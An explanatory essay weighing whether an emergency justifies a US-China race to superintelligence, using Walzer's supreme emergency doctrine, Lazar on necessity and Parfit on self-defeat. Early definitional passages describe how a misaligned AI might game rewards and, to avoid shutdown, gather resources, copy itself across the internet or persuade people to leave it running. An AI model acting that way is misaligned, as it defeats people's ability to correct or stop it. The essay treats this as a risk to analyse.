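# The objection that an emergency AI race defeats its own purpose

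## What is the emergency case for an AI race, and what is the objection?

An AI race is a contest between states, or between companies, to be the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to be decisive. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. Since 2024 several American writers, officials and politicians have argued that China must not build it first, and some of them say the survival of free societies is at stake. If they are right, the danger of a rival leading in advanced AI might justify putting speed ahead of ordinary limits, including safety rules. The race argument is the claim that it does.

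Critics reply with the self-defeat objection. They argue that an emergency can justify only measures that reduce the danger, and that a race without safety rules would increase it because nobody might be able to control the first systems built. The argument for the race would then fail by its own standard.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) instead reserves "AGI" for systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others mean by superintelligence. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short. AI that is good at AI research would help to build its own successor, which would do the research better still, in a loop that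 researchers call an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the work that AI coding agents already do for AI companies as arguably the early stages of this loop.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims. Alignment is difficult because developers train these systems by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that a capable system may find an unintended way to earn the reward, or may acquire another aim that produces the wanted behaviour in training but quite different behaviour afterwards.

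Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down powerful AI systems. A misaligned superintelligence could cause this without malice, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach once the system is shut down. It would therefore have reason to gather resources and keep itself running, perhaps by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it on. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043.

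A decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. If a hostile state has this lead and uses advanced AI to impose its will on others, perhaps permanently, the result is called rival domination.

The idea that extreme danger can suspend ordinary limits already appears in the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer used the phrase "supreme emergency" for an imminent and extreme danger to a political community that may permit acts otherwise forbidden. His chief example is Britain early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombers were almost the only weapon that could reach Germany. Walzer thought this danger could permit even the deliberate bombing of German cities, but only until Britain had other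 means of resisting. An AI race would expose people at home and abroad to a risk they have not accepted, though it would not normally involve killing anyone on purpose. An emergency would have to outweigh the wrong of imposing that risk.

### The race argument, step by step

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is near, and superintelligence may follow soon after it.
2. Whoever controls such AI first can overpower everyone else.
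3. A hostile state may get there first.
4. The result would be rival domination, which no free society can accept.
5. When a political community faces a danger of that order, limits that bind it in ordinary times give way if they stand between it and safety.
6. So constraints that slow the community's own AI development must give way.

The first four steps follow, with small changes, the four assumptions that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes to advocates of racing. The paper treats the case for racing as a claim about national self-interest, distinct from the moral claim that one country's victory would be better for the world. Neither claim needs step 5. A state that races out of self-interest only has to show that racing serves its interests, whereas a state that claims an emergency admits that it is overriding limits it would normally respect and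 asks to be excused.

The timing of AGI matters a good deal because a danger forty years away leaves time for less drastic measures. The 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. According to Rendall and colleagues, many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

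Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the fullest case that a lead in AI could let one side overpower everyone else, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in. The coalition facing it was no larger, but was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided munitions and stealth. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI could then give as great a military advantage as the coalition's lead of decades, and in a rapid intelligence explosion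 a few months might be enough.

A country with nuclear weapons is hard to overpower because it can destroy its attacker, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to get round this too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. This is the most speculative step in the argument. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. The emergency case depends heavily on this step. If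 AI brings a large advantage but not a decisive one, the losers of the race can recover, so a country has a serious national interest in winning but does not face an emergency.

The claim that a hostile state may get there first is modest, because it requires only a real possibility. Aschenbrenner granted in 2024 that American laboratories were ahead. But China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI, and within a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It might steal what it lacked, either the methods or the weights, which are the numbers that make up a finished model. Whether the Chinese leadership wants such a race is a separate question. Mateusz, writing in 2025, found it more interested in particular uses of AI than in world domination.

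According to the emergency case, the outcome would be intolerable because it could be permanent. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with obedient robotic police and machines able to check every citizen for disloyalty would not have this weakness, so there might never be a coup, a revolt or a later generation able to put things right. Aschenbrenner says he wants to preserve societies that can find and correct their mistakes because he does not know what the right values are. This is a better argument than the usual appeal to national superiority, and it explains how someone who is not a nationalist could favour racing.

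### Who has argued for racing, and in what terms

Talk of an AI race is older than talk of an AI emergency. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States would probably lose its "leadership position" to China within ten years if it did not act. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* describes how technology companies then used the race to argue against regulation; a lobbying group with money from Meta ran advertisements that called AI rules "pro-China legislation". A country can survive losing its leadership position, but a stronger idea, which Mateusz says arose in 2024, was that the winner would settle the future of civilisation.

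Aschenbrenner uses the language of emergency throughout. He writes that the "very survival" of the free world is at stake, that AGI is an existential challenge to national security, and that "we risk it all" if America and its allies lose. But he does not draw the conclusion in step 6. He wants laboratories secured against spies, computing clusters built on American soil, and closer work with the military, and he values a lead partly because it would leave time for safety.

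The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, voted unanimously for a report whose first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The twelve commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and have the defence secretary assign the project a "DX" rating, which moves its orders to the front of the queue with suppliers. The stated goal is American "AGI leadership". Although the commission took the wartime atomic bomb programme as its model, it did not claim in the recommendation that the nation's survival was in question, ask for any safety rule to be lifted, or attach any safety condition to the money. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (*US China commission pushes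 race to AGI*, 2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and brought up the space race and the Apollo programme, which were contests for prestige and advantage that a country could lose and still survive.

President Donald Trump was even plainer in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether it should, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said there could be guardrails, but attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". Mike Johnson,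 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closer to describing a danger. He said that losing the edge to China would be a "national security threat", though he also wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away".

Trump spoke about the AI race again at the United Nations on 22 September. *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and that America led China "by a lot". He said he would not "stifle growth" of something he considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI while promising to lead safely and responsibly. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) adds that he repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax.

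This appeal to national interest is hard to reconcile with an emergency, because a country with a large lead is not in imminent peril. Trump also doesn't need an emergency to justify the risks of speed, because he does not believe in the gravest of them. So none of the three asserts the whole argument from step 1 to step 6. Aschenbrenner argues that there is an emergency but wants to keep room for caution, while Trump, who is impatient with restraint, thinks the danger is exaggerated. The complete argument is still the one to test, since only an emergency could justify knowingly running a grave risk of this kind for the sake of speed.

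### The self-defeat objection

The objection accepts, for the sake of argument, that the emergency is real. It then proceeds in four steps.

1. An emergency justifies only measures that reduce the danger.
2. The danger here is that a free people loses power over its own future, and loss of control would bring that about just as rival domination would.
3. Racing without safety constraints raises that danger, because it adds more to the chance of losing control than it takes away from the chance of rival domination.
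4. So the emergency does not justify racing without safety constraints.

Step 1, the logical premise, is that an emergency cannot justify actions that make the danger worse. One can judge this without knowing anything about AI. A ship's captain in a storm may throw the owners' cargo overboard to keep the ship afloat, but he may not throw out the pumps on the ground that a lighter ship would reach harbour sooner. That excuse gets weaker as the storm gets worse, because the ship needs the pumps more. Advocates of racing can hardly reject the premise, since their claim to an exemption rests on the danger and the promise of averting it.

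Rendall and colleagues support step 3, the factual premise, with the prospect of a "race to the bottom" in safety practices and in the rules that govern them. Mateusz describes a similar mechanism, in which each side hurries and cuts corners, raising the chance of losing control. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this when he writes that a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". But the premise compares two risks, so showing that haste is dangerous isn't enough to establish it. Someone could grant that a race makes loss of control more likely and still hold that it reduces the risk of rival domination by more. The size of the risk of losing control is also uncertain. Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that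 it poses none.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. The objection has force because people dread a Chinese victory for fear of a future they can no longer steer or correct, and that is equally a reason to dread machines beyond anyone's control. If a Chinese victory were the only danger that counted, a reckless race that made it less likely would serve its purpose, however it ended. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a related point, and its subtitle calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. In Mateusz's summary, the paper argues that the race's dangers follow from the same assumptions that motivate it, chiefly that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.

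A government can race with or without safety constraints. It can spend more on chips and power stations, guard its laboratories, recruit researchers and deny components to its rival, all without skipping a safety test. Most of what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed is of this kind. A government can also gain time by shortening tests, releasing systems before anyone understands them, or refusing to make rules that would slow its companies down. The self-defeat objection is aimed first at this second kind of racing, in which the state gives up safety-critical constraints, meaning rules or practices whose removal makes a catastrophic failure more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further. They think racing itself involves a willingness to trade some safety for competitive advantage, and they argue that it is generally in no country's interest, not even the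 likely winner's.

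## What must an emergency measure achieve to be justified?

The idea that an emergency justifies only measures that reduce the danger comes from the ethics of war and self-defence. Philosophers in that field have worked out in some detail what a person or state must show before doing a harm that would ordinarily be wrong. A standard case is Walzer's example of a supreme emergency, the British bombing of German cities. It resembles the race argument in that a government facing a terrible enemy gave up a rule it had previously followed.

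### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, requires the danger to be both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Neither the imminent loss of a border province nor a distant horror qualifies. He requires both because governments in trouble tend to rely on closeness alone. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that a state's back is to the wall whenever it is about to lose, and that losing can mean anything from paying an indemnity to the murder of millions.

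Walzer considers Nazism horrifying enough to justify the exception, and calls the consequences of its final victory "literally beyond calculation, immeasurably awful". With some hesitation, he extends the exception to a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he describes a supreme emergency as a danger to a community's survival and its deepest values. He allows the community to do whatever is militarily necessary, provided that this does not cause an even greater disaster. His only example of such a disaster is the destruction of humanity.

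The danger was close from the summer of 1940, after France fell, to the summer of 1942. In June 1940 the British air force still forbade indiscriminate bombing, but in November, after a German raid on Coventry, it told crews to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 it had made built-up areas the aiming points and ruled out docks and aircraft factories. The stated purpose was to destroy civilian morale. The policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Walzer defends the early raids, though he still calls them a crime.

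Britain's excuse for the bombing did not last. In July 1942 Churchill himself observed that German losses in Russia and the arrival of American forces had opened other ways to win, but he still argued for heavier bombing. Most of the victims died after the emergency had passed. By then defenders of the raids had stopped arguing that bombing would prevent defeat and instead argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer thinks that is not enough to justify killing innocent people on purpose. A government that already has a large lead in AI and drops its safety rules to win faster is more like Britain in 1944, when it was trying to shorten the war, than Britain in 1940, when it was trying to avoid defeat.

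Walzer also rejects the emergency defence of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. He puts the British argument of 1940 as "if we don't do x, they will do y", where y is conquest and slaughter. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, said the bomb had saved the many lives that further fighting would have taken. But the United States itself would have continued the fighting, because it insisted on unconditional surrender, and it could have avoided much of the slaughter by asking for less. The scientists who first urged President Roosevelt to build the bomb did have an emergency in mind, since they feared Germany would build one. That emergency ended in November 1944, when they learned that German scientists had made little progress, but the programme continued.

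Some critics reject the supreme emergency exception entirely. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) argues that the ordinary rule of proportionality already gives leaders enough room to respond to extreme danger without aiming at civilians. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's doctrine as narrow and consistent with the rest of his thought. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* treats the doctrine less as a proposal to change the laws of war than as thinking aloud about very high stakes, and asks whether a country's enemies could use it too. In an AI race they surely could, since a Chinese government that feared American superintelligence could claim the same exemption on the same grounds. If Bellamy is right, the argument for racing has a problem whether or not racing works. The self-defeat objection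 grants the exception and asks whether racing works.

### Did the bombing work?

Churchill said in September 1940 that the bombers alone provided "the means of victory". Walzer comments that nobody had a right to such certainty, and within a year the British government learned how little the bombers were hitting.

Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to examine about 650 photographs that bombers had taken on 100 raids in June and July 1941. Until then the evidence had come largely from the crews. Their debriefings had seemed encouraging, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Butt Report of August 1941 concluded that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, the centre of German industry, the figure was one in ten,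 and on moonless nights one in fifteen. Since about a third of the aircraft had not attacked at all, only about one in five of those that set out had reached the target area, which, at five miles in radius, covered 78 square miles. The air force objected that the weather had been bad and that Butt had studied only a tenth of the flights. Postwar studies supported Butt, finding that nearly half the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

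Besides hitting their targets, the bombers had to do damage that made a German victory less likely. Cities were large enough to hit, but as War on the Rocks points out, nobody quite knew what damage to morale meant or how it would help win the war. The German raids on Britain seemed to have raised British morale. In 1942 Cherwell calculated that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, but other scientists sharply attacked his figures. According to Walzer, many experts believe the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries.

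Someone can be right about how terrible a Chinese victory in AI would be and still be wrong to think that skipping safety tests would prevent it. In the same way, someone could hate Nazism as much as Churchill did and still be wrong about what bombers could do to defeat it.

### Necessity, success and proportionality

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions that philosophers of self-defence generally agree defensive harm must meet. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to those of the person harmed, and the harm must be proportionate and necessary. Harm is proportionate if it does not outweigh the harm it averts, and necessary if no less harmful measure would avert the threat about as well. Philosophers often also require that the measure have a reasonable prospect of averting or reducing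 the threat, either as a separate success condition or as part of necessity.

On the simplest view of necessity, a defender who can stop an attacker either by killing her or by breaking her leg must break her leg. Lazar shows that this view is inadequate when the options differ in their chances of success. Suppose disarming the attacker would break one of her ribs and has a 0.5 chance of saving the defender's life, while shooting her dead has a 0.9 chance. If necessity meant choosing the least harmful measure with any chance at all, he would have to try to disarm her even if that had only a 0.1 chance of working. If necessity instead allowed whatever measure had the best chance, he could kill her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance. Neither result is plausible, and Lazar finds that any fixed threshold has similar problems.

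His solution is to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the extra risk one removes justifies the extra harm it does. Suppose one measure inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The harsher measure inflicts five more units of harm but averts only four more, so it is unnecessary. Jeff McMahan takes a similar view in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, where the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off between the chance of success and the expected harm.

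Proportionality then requires comparing a measure with doing no harm at all, while necessity also requires comparing it with every less harmful alternative. A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be unnecessary, because another would do nearly as well with much less harm. This matters because advocates of an AI race often compare it only with doing nothing.

Lazar gives less weight to harm to an attacker than to harm to a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates when harming a bystander is justified with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. That person has done nothing to lose his right to life, so killing him is justified only if the good achieved is substantially greater than the harm. Almost everyone whom an AI race would endanger is in his position, including most people in China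 and everyone in countries that have no part in the race.

Philosophers differ on how strict the success condition should be. Suzanne Uniacke, quoted in Husak's *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (2018), ties it to belief. On her view, someone who does not think force can fend off the threat "to some extent" cannot justify it as self-defence. Daniel Statman considers a much stricter version, on which an otherwise wrongful act is justified only if it achieves the defence. A failed attempt might be excusable, but not justified. Neither version is much use to a government deciding what to do, because sincere belief is too easy to form and nobody can know the outcome beforehand. A reasonable prospect of success on the available evidence is a more workable standard.

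Such conditions, taken seriously, might forbid nearly everything. Statman argues in *Can wars be fought justly?* (2011) that if every killing in war had to be necessary, most fighting would be unjust, and he suggests a more permissive reading of necessity for the killing of combatants. That reading does not relax the standard for harm to civilians. Some philosophers think attacks on civilians are wrong simply because they are never necessary. Lazar, in another article, examines this claim using research on how such attacks have worked in wars between states, in counterinsurgency and in terrorism.

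A defender may also be responsible for his own lack of gentler options. If he destroys his stun gun during an attack and can then save himself only by shooting, he has probably violated the necessity condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though philosophers disagree about whether shooting would then be wrong. Similarly, a government that broke off talks with its rival and cut its own safety research could not easily claim that it had no alternative to a reckless race.

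### Hopeless resistance

The standard counterexample to the success condition is resistance that cannot succeed but seems right anyway. In April 1943 German forces entered the Warsaw Ghetto to deport its remaining inhabitants, and Jewish fighters with few weapons and no prospect of rescue resisted. They did not expect to win, and few expected to survive. Hardly anyone thinks they did wrong, and Walzer's own book opens with an inscription from Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial in Jerusalem, that honours the rebels of the ghettos. Yet if force is justified only when it has a reasonable prospect of averting the threat, it seems the fighters should have submitted.

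Statman illustrates the problem with a man called Wayne, who is surrounded by a gang that wants to kill him. Wayne has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them before he dies. Statman thinks any theory that requires Wayne to submit is absurd. He answers that Wayne cannot save his life, but he can succeed in defending his honour by fighting. Other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe such resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong, or as giving the attackers what they deserve.

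These replies save the success condition by expanding what counts as success for a defender. That makes the condition easier to satisfy, because almost any fight can be described as a stand for honour. But a stand for honour is still a poor excuse for harming bystanders. The ghetto fighters weren't attacking bystanders when they shot at the men who had come to send them to their deaths. If Wayne could make his last stand only by blowing up a crowded street, his honour would not justify the bombing.

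A race without safety constraints would put bystanders at risk, and its critics say it would be worse than futile. The ghetto fighters faced almost certain death whether they fought or not, so resistance could hardly worsen their prospects. The self-defeat objection concerns a country that still has a good chance of avoiding catastrophe and would lower that chance by racing. If its government chose to risk everything rather than submit, it would be choosing that risk for millions of people who might prefer living under a rival's domination to losing everything to a machine.

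### How good must the odds be, and on whose evidence?

Nobody in 1940 could be sure that bombing would save Britain. Walzer therefore treats the decision to bomb as a wager of a determinate crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi triumph. He declines to put figures on the odds and doubts that his view would change unless they were very different. He thinks the bombing was more justifiable the more certain a German victory appeared without it. But he holds that a leader who sees a reasonable chance of another way must take it. Before making the wager, a leader must also have studied the case, sought the best advice and formed a view of the danger that is neither hysterical nor self-serving.

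Calling an evil "immeasurable" can seem to justify too much. If domination by a rival is immeasurably bad, even a tiny chance of averting it seems worth any ordinary crime, and an advocate of racing could defend almost anything. But the same reasoning counts against racing if racing might itself bring about another immeasurable evil. Since neither evil can then be called the larger, the choice depends on which course makes an evil of either kind less likely.

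If the bombing raids had achieved nothing, Britain would have committed a pointless crime and wasted bombers that others wanted for supporting ground troops, but the raids themselves would not have put the Nazis in power in London. A reckless AI race is different, because a country that loses its wager may bring about the kind of disaster it was trying to escape. Walzer permitted acting on uncertain odds when a measure might not help enough, and that permission is harder to extend to a measure that might do more harm than the enemy.

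Lazar sets no minimum chance of success, because under his method a measure with poor odds can still be justified if it is nearly harmless and there is no better option.

He also argues that we should judge defenders by the evidence available to a reasonable person in their place. He imagines someone who shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The defender didn't need to kill, but he had no way of knowing that. If we judged by all the facts, we would condemn nearly every lethal act of self-defence, because a perfectly placed shot could almost always have disabled the attacker without killing her. Governments should also be judged by the evidence available to them, so a decision to race may have been justified even if the race turns out badly for reasons that no reasonable official could have foreseen.

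But reasonable people look for evidence, especially when those who report success have a stake in it. British leaders could cite their bomber crews' encouraging reports until the Butt Report of August 1941. AI companies are in a similar position to the crews, since they do much of the testing of their own systems and stand to gain from releasing them quickly. A government that relied only on their assurances would have a weaker excuse than one that arranged for outsiders to check.

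An emergency measure is also harder to justify when the threat is uncertain. Lazar points out that soldiers are usually much less sure than people under direct attack that the threat they face is real and unjustified. The greater their doubt, the more weight they should give to the harm they may do and the less to the danger they may avert. In extreme cases, they should surrender or resist without violence. So if there is serious doubt that China is seeking domination through AI, an American government is less justified in imposing risks to stop it.

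If nobody can tell whether a race would raise or lower the danger, its advocate should not get the benefit of the doubt, because the advocate is asking for an exemption from ordinary limits. The advocate could say that emergencies leave no time for proof, but someone who cannot say whether a measure will help has not shown a reasonable prospect of success. Walzer argues similarly about the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the preface to the fourth edition of his book. He writes that the calculation in favour of war came out right only on an optimistic view of the costs, and he denies that leaders are morally allowed such optimism when they are imposing risks on other people.

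### Two ways to name the threat

A race without safety constraints would violate a different condition depending on how one defines the threat. If the threat is catastrophe from AI of any kind, rival domination and loss of control are two forms of the same danger. If it is rival domination alone, loss of control is a harm that a country risks while defending itself.

Some invented numbers make the difference clear. They treat the two catastrophes as alternatives, so that their chances can be added.

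| Policy | Chance of rival domination | Chance of loss of control | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Race without safety constraints | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Race with safety constraints | 13% | 8% | 21% |

If the threat is AI catastrophe of any kind, the race without constraints fails the success condition. The country set out to reduce a danger of 25 per cent and has raised it to 30. It has no success to weigh against the harm, so it can't claim to be acting in self-defence. This is the purest form of the objection, and the closest to what the philosopher Derek Parfit meant by a self-defeating theory. But adding the two chances together makes sense only if the catastrophes are about equally bad, or if both are bad for the same reason, such as people losing power over their own future.

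If the threat is rival domination alone, the same race easily meets the success condition, because it halves the danger from 20 per cent to 10. The extra 15 points of risk from loss of control now count under proportionality, so the critic has to compare the two harms. The race does more harm than it averts if the catastrophes are equally bad, but slightly less if rival domination is twice as bad, since the 10 points averted then count as 20. Even that might not justify the race, because the people at risk are mostly bystanders and the benefit should be substantially greater than the harm. But the dispute is now about how bad each outcome would be, and the critic can't settle that with the success condition alone.

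The last row of the table concerns necessity. Compared with a race that keeps its safety constraints, the reckless race lowers the chance of rival domination by only three percentage points and raises the chance of loss of control by 12. Even someone who thinks domination is twice as bad as loss of control, and therefore prefers the reckless race to no race, should reject it as unnecessary if the safer race is available. Whether the safer race is available and whether the real probabilities resemble these are questions of fact, as the accuracy of British bombers was.

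Advocates of racing name the threat as rival domination, since a rival is what alarmed them. Separating this threat from that of an uncontrollable superintelligence has some merit. The two have different causes and might have different victims, because a dominant China might leave some countries largely alone while an uncontrollable superintelligence might spare nobody. Naming them separately also makes it harder to hide a judgment about how bad each is inside a single total. But the narrow name makes success too easy to claim. A race that prevented rival domination would count as a success even if it led to an uncontrollable superintelligence, just as a drug that cleared an infection by poisoning the patient would count as a success if the infection were all that mattered.

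Walzer's exception does not cover measures that bring about a greater disaster. An advocate who relies on it must therefore compare the disaster a race might cause with the one it might prevent, even if they define the emergency narrowly. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence beyond human control would destroy humanity, and that risk would count against a reckless race even if China were the only threat that justified racing.

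## In what sense can an argument for racing defeat itself?

A policy defeats itself when following it makes its own aim harder to reach. This can happen in several ways, some of which don't show that the reasoning behind the policy is wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes these ways for theories about what people have reason to do. His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever will make their own life go best. Parfit asks whether people who follow such a theory achieve the aims it gives them less well than they otherwise would, and whether that would be a fault in the theory.

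### Parfit's kinds of self-defeat

A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well on the whole. It is directly self-defeating if they achieve its aims less well even though they succeed in doing what it requires. Either kind can be individual, when one person harms his own aims by following the theory, or collective, when the harm comes from several people following it.

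Parfit illustrates indirect individual self-defeat with a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The driver offers a passing stranger a large reward, payable at his house, for a lift home. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once he was home, paying would only cost him money, so he would not pay. The stranger can see this and leaves him there. The driver is stranded because of his character, even though he made no bad choice.

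This does not refute the self-interest theory. The driver would be better off as a man who keeps his promises, so according to the theory he should become one if he can. Parfit also sets aside plain incompetence. If a thief steals whenever he expects to get away with it, and the police keep catching him, he is at fault rather than the theory.

A group can also defeat its aims indirectly. If everybody always tried to make the world as good as possible, they would seldom act on their love for particular people or their interest in their work. Most happiness comes from such things, so the world might be worse. Again, this does not refute the theory, because the theory implies that people should keep these attachments.

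Direct self-defeat is more serious. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately about a crime they committed together. If both confess, each gets ten years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Each saves himself two years by confessing, whatever the other does. The self-interest theory is directly collectively self-defeating here because if both suspects follow it, both confess and serve ten years when they could have served two.

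A single person who follows the self-interest theory cannot defeat his own aims this directly, because the theory never requires him to do what would make his life go worse. He can if he follows a theory based only on what he wants at the time. Parfit's example is his own untidiness. At each moment he best achieved what he then wanted by spending no energy on tidying up, but because he never did, he achieved less at every later moment.

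Whether direct self-defeat refutes a theory depends on what the theory is for. Parfit thinks the prisoner's dilemma doesn't refute the self-interest theory, because that theory is about how each person can do best for himself, and each prisoner did. A morality, however, has to cover how we should all act. Under ordinary morality, parents should put their own children first. But if every poor fisherman catches all he can to feed his children, fish stocks fall and all the children eat less than if everyone had held back. Parfit concludes that we should revise this part of morality so that each parent holds back if enough others do. He applies the same reasoning to governments that put their own citizens first.

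### Four claims about racing

The race argument is narrower than a theory of this kind, because it recommends only one means, speed, to one end, safety from a rival. A government could follow this advice exactly and become less safe. For example, a laboratory that skips a test before each new model may gain a week every time and still end up with a system it cannot control.

That would show only that racing is a bad means to safety. The government should then stop racing because it wants to be safe, just as the driver should become trustworthy because he wants to get home. The self-defeat objection therefore gives nobody a reason to care less about being dominated by a rival.

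An advocate of racing might answer that if a hasty laboratory loses control of its AI, the laboratory is to blame, just as the thief was. That is fair if the plan requires laboratories to be careful. But a race without safety constraints requires them to skip the checks that would catch their mistakes, so the mistakes are a predictable result of following the plan.

Critics who call racing self-defeating may be making any of four claims:

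1. Racing makes the country that races less safe, whatever its rival does.
2. Racing is best for each country, but every country is worse off if all of them race.
3. The premises of the race argument imply a danger that its advocates ignore.
4. Racing creates the rival that the country fears.

People often confuse these claims, although the first two cannot both be true of the same country. If racing makes a country less safe whatever its rival does, it should stop even if its rival doesn't. If racing is best for each country, stopping alone would be against either country's interests, and only an agreement could help.

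A critic who claims that racing makes a country less safe has to compare the country's total danger from rival domination and loss of control with and without the race, while holding the rival's behaviour fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to making this claim. They argue that even a winner with perfectly obedient AI would face other dangers. A rival might start a war to stop it, someone might seize the AI and misuse it, institutions might collapse under rapid change, or people might gradually hand their decisions over to machines. But they leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, so they do not claim that racing is a mistake whatever the rival does.

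The claim that racing is best for each country but worse for all depends on how governments rank the possible outcomes. A critic would have to show that each side would gain by racing even if it knew the other would hold back, and that both would still prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government that races purely out of national interest could accept all this and race anyway, just as each prisoner confesses in the prisoner's dilemma. It wouldn't be contradicting itself, because it never claimed that its policy would be good for everyone.

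A government that appeals to an emergency is more exposed to the objection, because it claims a moral exemption that every other frightened government could also claim. Under Parfit's revised morality, it should hold back if enough others did. With only two countries in the race, "enough" means both, since a country that held back alone would do worse than if neither had. So even this version of the objection does not require either country to stop by itself.

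The claim that racing creates the rival needs evidence of what the rival planned and what changed those plans. Rendall and colleagues write in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. Records showing that Chinese leaders sped up their programme in response to American moves would support this warning, while evidence that the programme was already under way for other reasons would weaken it. The order of events alone cannot show that American moves caused a rival's programme. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and that a dangerous arms race followed. But the Soviet Union might have built a bomb whatever the Americans did.

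A country can also create its own rival by failing to protect its work from theft. Spies passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and an American superintelligence project might supply China with methods and finished models that it could not have produced alone. Evidence about the security of AI laboratories helps in judging this risk, whatever Chinese leaders intend.

If one country's racing makes the other more likely to race, the two are not in a true prisoner's dilemma, because Parfit's definition requires that neither side's choice affect the other's. For this reason, Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a prisoner's dilemma. Each side could see what the other was building and had to make similar decisions repeatedly, so restraint by one might have led to restraint by the other. Unlike the prisoner, a country in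 that position may have a selfish reason to hold back.

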